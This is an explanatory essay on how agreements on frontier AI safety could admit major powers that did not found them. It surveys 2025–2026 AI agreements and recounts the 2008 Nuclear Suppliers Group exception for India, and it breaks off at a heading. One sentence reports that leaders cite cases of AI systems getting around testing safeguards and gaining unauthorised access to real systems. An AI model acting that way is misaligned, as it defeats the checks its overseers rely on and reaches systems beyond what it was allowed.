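# How agreements on frontier AI safety could bring in major powers that did not found them

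## The question, and who stands outside which AI agreement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, help with research and operate other programs. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Since December 2025, several groups of governments have signed texts about this technology, some on safety and some on supply chains. Five matter most for the question of membership, and each lacks the United States, China or both.

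None of the five is a binding safety agreement. If a group of governments did agree on binding safety rules, a power that builds frontier AI, or soon could, might stay outside. The question is what the group could require of that power, how anyone could check that it complied, and what access each side would give the other.

### Chips, data centres and the missing developer

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and code, and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its predictions improve. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and link many thousands of them in data centres with their own power and cooling. This processing power is usually called compute, and engineers count it in chips or in total operations (FLOP). Running the finished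 model for users takes more of the same chips.

According to Raja Mohan's *India and the United States* (2026), Google plans to spend US$15 billion on a gigawatt-scale AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Raja Mohan also reports that export rules the Biden administration issued in January 2025 capped GPU imports for a middle tier of countries that included India, and that the cap obstructed India's efforts to train large models. The Trump administration has since been reversing that policy. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other researchers argue, in a note announced in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), that countries with neither leading models of their own nor the hardware to train them will have to choose "between dependence and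 weakness".

A safety rule that omits a major developer has an obvious gap.

Suppose twenty states require independent testing before any company releases a frontier model. A developer in a twenty-first state skips the tests, and its model turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks. Hospitals in the twenty states are as exposed to that model as hospitals in the twenty-first. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone in the twenty states can download and run the model.

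Over time, the rule also comes under pressure in the twenty states where it applies. Companies there have paid for testing and waited for the results, and they will tell their governments that a foreign rival has used the time to overtake them. A partial rule is still useful because it covers the models that members' own companies build, and if those companies lead the field, it may cover most of the danger. But members cannot remove the remaining danger by tightening the rules for their own companies.

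### Club, founding agreement, outsider, exception

An AI safety club is a group of states that accept common safety rules for frontier AI and give each other benefits that outsiders lack. The club needs these benefits because reluctant states would otherwise have little reason to join, and its safety rules distinguish it from a trade arrangement.

The founding agreement is the text in which a club's first members set its rules. It may or may not include rules for joining later.

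An outsider is a state with major AI capability, or the means to build it, that has not joined a given agreement. A country with no frontier developer and few data centres is not an outsider in this sense, even if it signs nothing. A state can be an outsider to one agreement and a founder of another.

An exception gives one named outsider benefits that the rules reserve for states meeting a general condition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states that sets common conditions for nuclear trade, made one for India in 2008. A club that relaxes the condition for every state has changed its rules rather than made an exception.

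### Two safety texts without the United States and China

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders who signed it point to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They then make three requests:

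- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

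Verification here means the ways one party gains confidence that another is keeping its commitments. The leaders ask states only to explore an institution that could provide verification.

Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026, in Finnish). Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. The number can keep rising because the Call remains open to leaders of other countries and sets no conditions for endorsement. The United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were not on the list at launch, but their leaders could endorse the Call at any time.

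*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, described the initiative as the work of "a club of Western presidents and prime ministers" and likened it to the early nuclear arms treaties. The leaders interviewed for the article regard the United States as reluctant to address the risks. "Western" is a little loose, since Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and Singapore were on the launch list. The Call also does not create a club in the stricter sense, because its signatories get nothing that other states lack.

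The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security followed on 9 November 2026, after a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted. The French presidency published it under another name, as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The version on the Dutch government's site, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes the signatories:

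- Governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- Companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

The Dutch list is the official record, so its count of nine countries and nine companies is safer to use than press counts, which differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. It also reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

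The signatories go further than the Call by making promises of their own. Governments, researchers and developers commit to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also commit to share information and give early warning. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to set up mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

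Many of these commitments are weak. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The common framework has no deadline, and the signatories set no penalty for a company or government that falls short. Stanciuc reported that the signatories had not agreed on shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked means of enforcement. The text has no clause on later signatories.

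OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, American companies that are among the most important AI developers, have signed the Declaration, although the US government has not. They can test and disclose without waiting for their government. But the signatories commit to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, and to oversight by those authorities. For an American company, the most obvious authority is the US government, which has promised nothing. If one of these companies went back on its commitments, the nine governments could complain and use whatever domestic law they have over its business in their own countries, but the Declaration would give them no additional power.

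### The organisation in Shanghai

China has founded an AI agreement of its own. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered there. Goldin (2026), in *AI Briefing*, names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, along with other states in Africa and Asia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan are not members.

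China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. Goldin thinks it appeals to countries that have felt underrepresented in Western-led discussions of AI, and to states that keep their distance from the United States. Members' obligations are much less clear. Goldin leaves open whether the organisation will issue binding technical standards or only give advice, and expects its first standard to show which. She reports no terms for states that want to join later.

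The Western governments that signed in Paris see China as the obvious outsider. The new organisation in Shanghai has the same problem with the United States, so a safety standard it issued would not cover American developers.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has put its diplomatic effort into supply chains. It leads Pax Silica, a grouping covering the whole AI supply chain, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Israel signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Indian news agency ANI (2025). India joined in February 2026, and ten more countries signed in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the total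 after the June signings at 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

China's absence is deliberate. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China on these supply chains.

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members say they intend to cooperate on investment security and on protecting sensitive technology, and that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, including chips and frontier models. They accept no rule on testing models or limiting dangerous ones. According to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, told the June summit that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction, and he called the grouping "an action platform, not another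 international bureaucracy". At the same summit, 35 economies signed a separate statement in favour of pro-growth AI policy.

The founding text has no clause on joining, yet the membership more than tripled in half a year. The missing clause therefore need not keep applicants out when the leading member wants more members, but it leaves them with no published standard to meet. Bean records complaints that the membership is inconsistent, with Canada and Mexico left out.

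On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists them from the State Department's press release: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, names the same ten. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relayed the Financial Times on the day of signing, counted one fewer.

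These ten governments agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The partners commit to work together to protect both, call for stronger enforcement of their national policies and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience. The Times of Oman report mentions no penalties, outside inspection or procedure for later signatories. The partners' security aim is to keep AI technology out of hostile hands, which is different from making the technology itself safe. Chinese commentators took this aim as directed at China and complained of an "exclusive small circle" in Science and Technology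 Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

### Who is outside what

| Agreement | Date | Members | Main promise | Does it bind? | Later joiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; no United States or China | None of their own; they call for testing, incident reporting and work towards an international institution | No | Open to leaders of other countries |
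| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Nine governments, nine companies; no United States or China | Common evaluation framework, incident sharing, shutdown mechanisms | No penalties or inspectors | No clause |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 countries, including China; no United States, EU, United Kingdom or Japan | To establish the organisation | Force of future standards unclear | No terms reported |
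| Pax Silica | 12 December 2025 | Seven founders, later 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan; no China | Supply-chain cooperation, access for trusted partners | Statement of intent | No clause, but membership has grown |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | United States and nine partners; no China | Joint protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure | No penalties reported | No procedure reported |

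Some states appear in several rows. The United Kingdom signed in Paris and San Francisco and helped found Pax Silica. Kazakhstan endorsed the Call and helped found the Shanghai organisation. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) also places it in Pax Silica.

That freedom may not last. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* that in August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not also join China's framework. If Washington enforced this, Kazakhstan would have to choose between the two. A future safety club could face the same problem, because a state might have to leave another agreement before joining.

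The table also shows why none of the five is an AI safety club. The Call and the Paris Declaration deal with safety but offer members almost nothing exclusive. The Paris signatories intend to put their evaluation results in a public repository, where non-signatories can read them. This is good for safety but gives the United States and China no reason to sign. Pax Silica members, by contrast, can hope for chips and models without having to accept a safety rule in return.

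### No binding club yet

As of early December 2026, no group of countries has a binding agreement on frontier AI safety that includes verification. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including senior staff of leading AI companies, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). Governments have not yet done so.

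The EU's AI Act is binding, including on foreign companies that offer their models on the European market. But because it is EU legislation, a state outside the EU cannot join it by accepting its safety rules, and gains no chips or models by copying them.

The leaders of the largest powers have not filled this gap either. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026). It covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk, but does not mention AI. The United States and China may still get further in their own dialogue on AI, and some proposals would instead build a coalition around the G7 democracies.

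The terms on which a safety club would admit an outsider therefore still have to be worked out. They have not yet been tested in any AI agreement, and most of the practical evidence comes from older regimes, especially the one for nuclear trade.

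## How the nuclear suppliers made an exception for India

The closest precedent for admitting an outsider on special terms comes from nuclear trade. On 6 September 2008 the 45 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agreed that their exporters could sell reactors, fuel and nuclear technology to India for civilian use. India had nuclear weapons, had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and could not meet the group's main condition of supply. The US government had campaigned for the decision for three years. Most of the texts are public, and some of the others have leaked.

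### The treaty, the 1974 explosion and the 1992 rule

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check their nuclear material. India first tested a device in 1974, so the treaty classifies it as a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons, and it could join only by giving them up.

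India made that first device with Canadian and American imports meant for peaceful purposes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*. Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, responded by authorising secret talks among the main nuclear exporters. Declassified documents from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, show that governments on both sides of the Cold War took part. The exporters first met as the "London Club" and later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group's *Why was the NSG created* still traces its origin to the 1974 explosion. The NSG is a voluntary group whose members agree on export guidelines by consensus, and each government applies them when it licenses its own companies' sales.

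At first, a buyer had to accept safeguards only on what it imported, so it could run an uninspected programme beside the inspected one. The members closed that gap in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. From then on, a buyer had to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its current and future activities, which diplomats call full-scope or comprehensive safeguards. The text appears in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). According to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the US non-profit NTI, the members wrote this requirement into their guidelines in 1993 as a condition for any significant new supply to non-nuclear-weapon states.

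The condition did not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states, but it did apply to India, which could not meet it while keeping a weapons programme. Varadarajan (2008) writes in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Hindu, that the tighter rules were meant to force countries outside the system to choose between nuclear weapons and civilian supplies. India kept its weapons and went without most imports. The condition still applies to other non-nuclear-weapon states, and VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) lists it among the current conditions of supply.

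### What Bush and Singh agreed

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced an exchange of promises. The following March, India's Ministry of External Affairs set out both countries' promises in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006).

Bush would ask Congress to change American law, and would work with other governments to change international rules to allow nuclear trade with India. He would also encourage partners to send fuel to the Indian reactors at Tarapur, and consult them about letting India into two international research projects. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and place them under safeguards. It would also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more authority to look for hidden weapons work.

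The Indian government added several commitments that it regarded as already fulfilled, including export controls and a halt to nuclear testing. It also recorded that both sides had agreed the purpose of the exercise was "not to constrain India's strategic programme", meaning its nuclear weapons.

India's weapons programme had grown out of its civilian research, so the two shared sites, staff and material. The government decided what to call civilian by asking whether inspections at a facility would harm national security. It also kept back any facility inside a larger military hub, even if the facility itself did no military work. The resulting separation plan covered these facilities:

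- **Power reactors:** India would open 14 of the 22 that were running or under construction, in phases between 2006 and 2014.
- **Fast breeder reactors:** India kept both out. A breeder produces more weapons-usable material than it consumes as fuel.
- **Research reactors:** India would shut down one, CIRUS, in 2010, and move the fuel core of another, Apsara, to a place where inspectors could reach it.
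- **Fuel and reprocessing plants:** India would open some fuel facilities, the storage pools for used fuel at Tarapur and in Rajasthan, and the Tarapur reprocessing plant for particular runs.
- **Other sites:** India called three heavy-water plants and nine research institutes civilian, but considered safeguards irrelevant to them.
- **Future reactors:** India alone would decide which were civilian.

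Six of the 14 reactors already came under safeguards through older agreements, according to the Arms Control Association. India therefore opened eight of the 16 reactors that inspectors did not yet cover, and kept the other eight closed. The government pointed out that the share of its reactor capacity under safeguards would rise from 19% to 65%, but part of that rise comes from two reactors under construction that were among the six, rather than from new concessions.

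In return for permanent safeguards, India wanted a permanent supply of fuel. The US government offered to write supply assurances into a bilateral agreement and to help India negotiate a fuel agreement with the IAEA. It also offered to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to last the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies failed anyway, it would call together other suppliers, such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore them.

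### Two American texts

In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which permitted nuclear trade with India but set conditions. If India tested a weapon, that trade would end unless the president intervened. Congress supported a fuel reserve only for "reasonable reactor operating requirements", much less than the lifetime reserve India wanted. It also kept the final vote on the bilateral agreement.

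The two governments completed that agreement in July 2007. It is usually called the 123 agreement, after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that governs such deals. *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava 2008) reports that the United States kept the right to end cooperation if India tested a nuclear weapon, but that the two governments would first consult for up to 12 months.

India's foreign ministry said that India would follow "the 123 Agreement alone" in the Embassy of India's *Response by MEA Official Spokesperson to news report regarding the Civil Nuclear* (2008). The Hyde Act bound the American government, and Indian officials did not want its conditions to reappear in anything India signed.

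### Safeguards on facilities that India chose

The IAEA had previously negotiated a separate agreement for each facility it inspected in India. The *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) was instead a single text to which India could add facilities over time.

India first decides that conditions are suitable and files a declaration of its civilian facilities. It then notifies the IAEA of each facility it wants to offer, "on the basis of its sole determination". The facility is added to an annex to the agreement, and safeguards apply from the day the IAEA receives the notification. Inspectors may audit records, measure and sample nuclear material, and check instruments. The number of routine visits to a reactor depends on how much nuclear material it holds or could produce. Inspectors make no routine visits for the smallest quantities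 and up to twelve a year for larger ones, and they have access at all times for the largest. Safeguards also cover plutonium from a listed reactor.

India has much less freedom to take a facility off the list. India and the IAEA must agree that the facility can no longer be used for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. However, the preamble allows India to take undefined "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop. Indian officials suggested that safeguards would last only as long as supplies did. An IAEA source told the Arms Control Association that a preamble creates no rights or obligations, and India and the IAEA never published a shared interpretation.

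The agreement nearly brought down Singh's government. Communist parties that had kept his coalition in power objected to closer ties with the United States, while the opposition Bharatiya Janata Party warned that the deal would cripple the weapons programme. Singh went ahead and survived a confidence vote on 22 July 2008 by 275 to 256.

Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, complained to the IAEA that the agency's board was about to approve an agreement without knowing which facilities it would cover. India circulated a list of the facilities ten days later, and the board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August. India signed it in February 2009, and it entered into force that May.

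### The first meeting in Vienna

The NSG still had to lift its own rule, and any single member could block the change. On 6 August the United States sent the other members a draft that set no conditions on India, as the Indian government had asked.

New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, explained his objections to the American ambassador on 20 August, according to the leaked cable *New Zealand has Conditions for Us-India Deal* (US Embassy Wellington, 2008). Goff said that other countries had given up nuclear programmes and signed the NPT, so giving India benefits without requiring it to meet the same criteria would be a double standard. He did not want to stop the deal but had five conditions for it. He accepted that India had been a better nuclear citizen than Pakistan, but suspected that without the conditions France and Russia might put sales first. The embassy added that Goff's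 party was behind in the polls before an election, and that it would be "political suicide" for him to look soft on non-proliferation.

At the first meeting, on 21 and 22 August, several governments proposed more than 50 amendments in total. Six of them worked as a group: Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'* (Varadarajan, 2008) reproduces their joint opening statement. In it, the six recognised India's energy needs and promised that their amendments would not obstruct civilian cooperation. They argued that every substantive amendment drew on ideas already in UN Security Council resolutions, members' own laws or existing supply agreements.

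That was a strong argument against the American position, because the Hyde Act was one of those laws. It became stronger on 2 September, when Howard Berman, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released answers that the Bush administration had given his committee in confidence. In them, the administration said its fuel assurances were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. At the second meeting, which opened on 4 September, New Zealand and Ireland asked why the NSG should settle for less than American law required.

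### India's statement and the final wording

Germany, which chaired the NSG, suggested the way out. According to *Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan, 2008), German diplomats had been urging India for at least a month to declare its non-proliferation policies in writing. India worried that others would treat such a declaration as a condition. It first tried the idea in a letter to the German foreign minister, who was impressed. India then prepared a version for all the members.

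In *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), issued on 5 September, India repeated that it would keep its voluntary moratorium on testing and would not use nuclear weapons first. It said it would support negotiations on a treaty to end production of material for weapons, and would not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce both reactor fuel and the explosive material for a bomb. India also said it was working on an Additional Protocol for its civilian facilities and had brought its export controls into line with the NSG's guidelines.

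Almost none of this was new, but one European diplomat told Varadarajan that circulating the statement was the turning point, because reluctant governments now had a fresh Indian commitment to refer to. Ireland and several others objected that a declaration could not replace an explicit condition. India refused to let the NSG attach the statement to its decision.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group compromised on the wording of the final text, *INFCIRC/734* (2008), in which they adopt the new policy "based on" India's commitments and actions, "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008". Argentina and Brazil then had "without prejudice to national positions thereon" added, because they opposed tighter limits on enrichment and reprocessing. A European diplomat saw a strong link between India's promises and the decision, but Indian officials thought the Argentine and Brazilian addition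 had loosened it.

New Zealand's five conditions show how far the critics got:

| What New Zealand wanted | What the NSG adopted |
|---|---|
| The Hyde Act's sanctions after an Indian test, extended to all members | A duty to meet if any member sees a need, with joint action only by consensus |
| An Additional Protocol as a condition of supply | A note that India had committed to sign one |
| Limits on transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology | The existing guidelines, which urge restraint |
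| A regular review, perhaps every two years | Notice of approved transfers at each plenary, and consultation on how the exception is working |
| Return of fuel and supplies to all suppliers if India ended safeguards on its own | No such clause |

The Carnegie Endowment (2008) called the changes superficial and said the decision contained none of the Hyde Act's conditions. Varadarajan thought a few of the changes mattered. He wrote that the most important one for the governments worried about non-proliferation was the reference to India's statement. He also listed three "minor but important" changes, including the duty to meet when a member raised a concern. Both descriptions are fair, because those governments won a mention of India's promises and a procedure for complaining about India, but no automatic consequences.

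### How the last objections fell away

Assurances outside the text also helped persuade some of the critics. The European diplomat said his government joined mainly because of two of them, that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment and that members would consider India's compliance before approving any transfer. Varadarajan (2008), in *wapos non news on enr at nsg*, reported that the first assurance was informal and that some members blocked an attempt to have the chair record it. Several governments instead repeated the assurances in their national statements. The United States could also argue that a specific ban was unnecessary, because members were already negotiating general criteria for such exports, and one draft criterion would have excluded states outside the NPT.

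The United States also put pressure on other governments. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, made at least two dozen calls in two days, according to *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*. Bush reportedly telephoned President Hu Jintao of China. The European diplomat said that American pressure had reached "the highest levels" of several governments. A senior Indian official told Varadarajan that the remaining critics were a problem as long as they stayed together, but that "none of them wanted to be the last man standing".

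The group of objectors broke up overnight. Mainstream Weekly, an Indian magazine, reported that the Netherlands and Norway gave way once the text referred to India's statement, and Switzerland followed by one in the morning on 6 September. Austria, China, Ireland, Japan and New Zealand were still holding out when the meeting adjourned. Japan agreed first, then China, then the other three. An American official said Austria and New Zealand were last, while Srivastava named Austria and Ireland. *What Happens in Vienna …* (Lewis, 2008) reports that the same official told congressional staff the United States had made no side deals. Some of the staff found this hard to believe, since the text had changed so little.

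The three governments defended the outcome at home. Austria pointed to India's pledges not to start an arms race or share nuclear technology, VOA reported. Goff said India had addressed New Zealand's concerns "to a significant degree", according to Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008). Ireland's foreign minister, Micheál Martin, told parliament that his government had accepted the deal "reluctantly" once it was clear that a very large majority of the suppliers group favoured it. An opposition politician accused him of capitulation, The Irish Times reported in *Higgins accuses Government of 'rolling over' on Indian nuclear deal*.

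New Zealand also said for the record that it expected the exception to become "null and void" if India tested a nuclear weapon. Japan and Ireland made similar statements. These statements did not change the text the members had adopted, but they show what some members thought they were agreeing to, which could matter if the NSG ever has to meet about a test.

### The vote in Congress

Bush sent the 123 agreement to Congress on 10 September. The Hyde Act required lawmakers to wait 30 continuous days before voting, but they voted sooner. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, the House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate by 86 to 13 on 1 October.

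Berman allowed a quick vote in exchange for Rice's promise to make it the US government's "highest priority" to persuade the NSG to ban enrichment and reprocessing exports to states outside the NPT. Senators rejected an amendment to clarify that US policy was to end nuclear trade with India if it tested a nuclear weapon. The amendment's opponents said existing law already made this clear.

The NSG had lifted its rule for every supplier at once, but American companies could not sell to India until Congress acted. Russia and France already had preliminary agreements with India ready to sign. Berman had warned in August that a hurried NSG decision would give other countries an unfair head start. Once the NSG had decided, the risk of losing sales to those countries became a reason for Congress to hurry.

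### The ledger

In the NSG's decision, the members "have taken note of steps that India has voluntarily taken". India had made many commitments, but few were both new and binding.

| India's commitment | Was it new? | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate civilian from military facilities | Yes, from July 2005 | A voluntary plan, with India choosing the facilities |
| Accept safeguards on civilian facilities | Yes, for eight more reactors | Yes, once India lists a facility under its IAEA agreement |
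| Sign an Additional Protocol for civilian facilities | Yes, from July 2005 | A promise to sign; its terms would bind only once in force |
| Keep export controls in line with NSG guidelines | Partly; the main Indian law dates from May 2005 | Yes in Indian law; adherence to the guidelines was India's own undertaking |
| Not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it | No, India described it as existing policy | A policy pledge |
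| Continue the moratorium on nuclear tests | No, an earlier government had declared it | No |
| Work towards a treaty ending production of material for weapons | Listed in July 2005; repeated in 2008 | No, only a readiness to negotiate |

The safeguards agreement is the firmest of India's commitments. The Arms Control Association considered the Additional Protocol largely symbolic because India would keep a weapons sector closed to inspectors. On the testing moratorium, Mukherjee told India's parliament that the country had "the sovereign right to test" and would do so if its national interest required it. He said the only restraint was India's own voluntary policy.

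In return, members of the NSG may sell India specialised nuclear equipment and fuel, along with goods that have both nuclear and ordinary uses, for civilian facilities under safeguards. The decision permits these sales but does not require them. The NSG's chair consults India about changes to the guidelines, although India has no vote on them. India also received the fuel assurances and the 123 agreement from the United States.

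The Indian government had large plans for this trade. In 2006 it put its nuclear capacity at about three gigawatts. A year later Prime Minister Manmohan Singh called a target of 20 gigawatts by 2020 "modest" and said international cooperation could double it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. Singh also valued the change in status. In his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), he welcomed the NSG's decision as the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream."

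The bargain did not require India to join the NPT or the treaty banning nuclear tests, reduce its arsenal, or stop making material for weapons. India kept eight power reactors and both its fast breeder reactors closed to inspectors. Srivastava, who favoured the deal, thought it pointless to ask India to sign the NPT, because the treaty did not allow it to join as a nuclear-weapon state and India would not disarm. Critics of the deal worried that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs.

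### India's bid for membership

The 2008 decision allowed India to take part in nuclear trade but did not make it a member of the group. India applied for full membership in 2016. By then it could already make nuclear deals much as a member could, so the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, thinks it mainly wanted the prestige of membership. The institute also thinks that India misjudged the opposition and staked so much of its reputation on the bid that withdrawing would have done more damage than being turned down.

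China blocked India's application, as The Strategist's *Why New Zealand should back India’s bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers* recounts, and restated its position in 2019. It wants the NSG to first settle how to treat any applicant outside the NPT, which points towards common criteria for membership. Pakistan applied within days of India in May 2016, so a rule for one applicant would immediately raise the question of how to treat the other. The order of entry also matters, because if India joined first, it could use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out.

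New Zealand, Ireland and Austria had also opposed India's membership because it had not signed the NPT, according to the New Zealand Labour Party's *Luxon quick to give away principled position on nukes* (2025). New Zealand's position softened in March 2025, when Prime Ministers Christopher Luxon and Narendra Modi "acknowledged the value of India joining" in a joint statement quoted in Asia Pacific Report's *Hipkins accuses PM of undermining NZ’s nuclear-free stance in India memo*. The Labour Party, then in opposition, accused Luxon of abandoning a long-held objection.

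The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown to 48 members, any one of which can still refuse India membership, and China's objection is enough to keep it out. In late 2026, ten years after India applied, its bid still appears to be pending.

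## The case for an exception negotiated with one power

Few supporters of the exception for India claimed that its terms were ideal. Nicholas Burns, who negotiated the separation plan for the United States, admitted to reporters in New Delhi on 2 March 2006 that it was "not a perfect deal", because India would keep part of its nuclear industry for weapons (*Press Briefing by Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs Nick Burns*, 2006). He argued that isolating India for another 30 years would be worse.

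An AI safety club could reason the same way about a powerful outsider. Members would ask which commitments the outsider was willing to make and decide whether those were worth having, instead of waiting for it to accept the general rules.

### India would not give up its weapons

Robert Joseph, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told senators in November 2005 that India had "no intention of relinquishing its nuclear weapons" or of joining the NPT as a state without them. Some critics wanted India to stop making material for weapons, ratify the test-ban treaty or join the NPT before any nuclear trade began. In *Prepared Remarks of Robert G. Joseph* (2005), he replied that such conditions would probably end the negotiations. He wanted to secure what India had already offered and ask for more later.

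The Indian government objected to unequal treatment as well as to disarmament. Shyam Saran, then India's foreign secretary, explained that India had stayed out of the NPT because the treaty discriminated between states with and without nuclear weapons (*Nuclear Non-Proliferation and International Security*, 2005). Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told parliament that "India will never accept discrimination" and that India would act only as the United States fulfilled its own promises (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh in Parliament*, 2005). Ashley Tellis, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told a congressional committee that the U.S.-India agreement was "the only accord possible" because no other framework protected both countries' core security interests (*The U.S.-India "Global Partnership"*, 2006).

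A state that wants good terms has reason to say it will never accept worse ones, so India's statements are weak evidence by themselves. Its behaviour is better evidence, since it had gone without most nuclear imports for years and had still kept its weapons. Condoleezza Rice told the Senate that earlier restrictions had "no effect" on India's development of nuclear weapons and had not prevented the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 (Rice, *The U.S.-India Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2006). "No effect" is probably too strong, because nobody knows how large India's arsenal would have become with free access to foreign uranium.

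The evidence that India would refuse to disarm is also much stronger than the evidence that it would refuse every smaller condition. Rice said India would never accept a limit on its arsenal that left out China and Pakistan, but it might have accepted one that included them. Joseph's warning about deal-breakers was the judgement of an official who wanted the deal to pass. India's refusal to disarm was a good reason to negotiate an exception, but it did not prove that the United States had obtained the best terms available.

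### Some inspection or none

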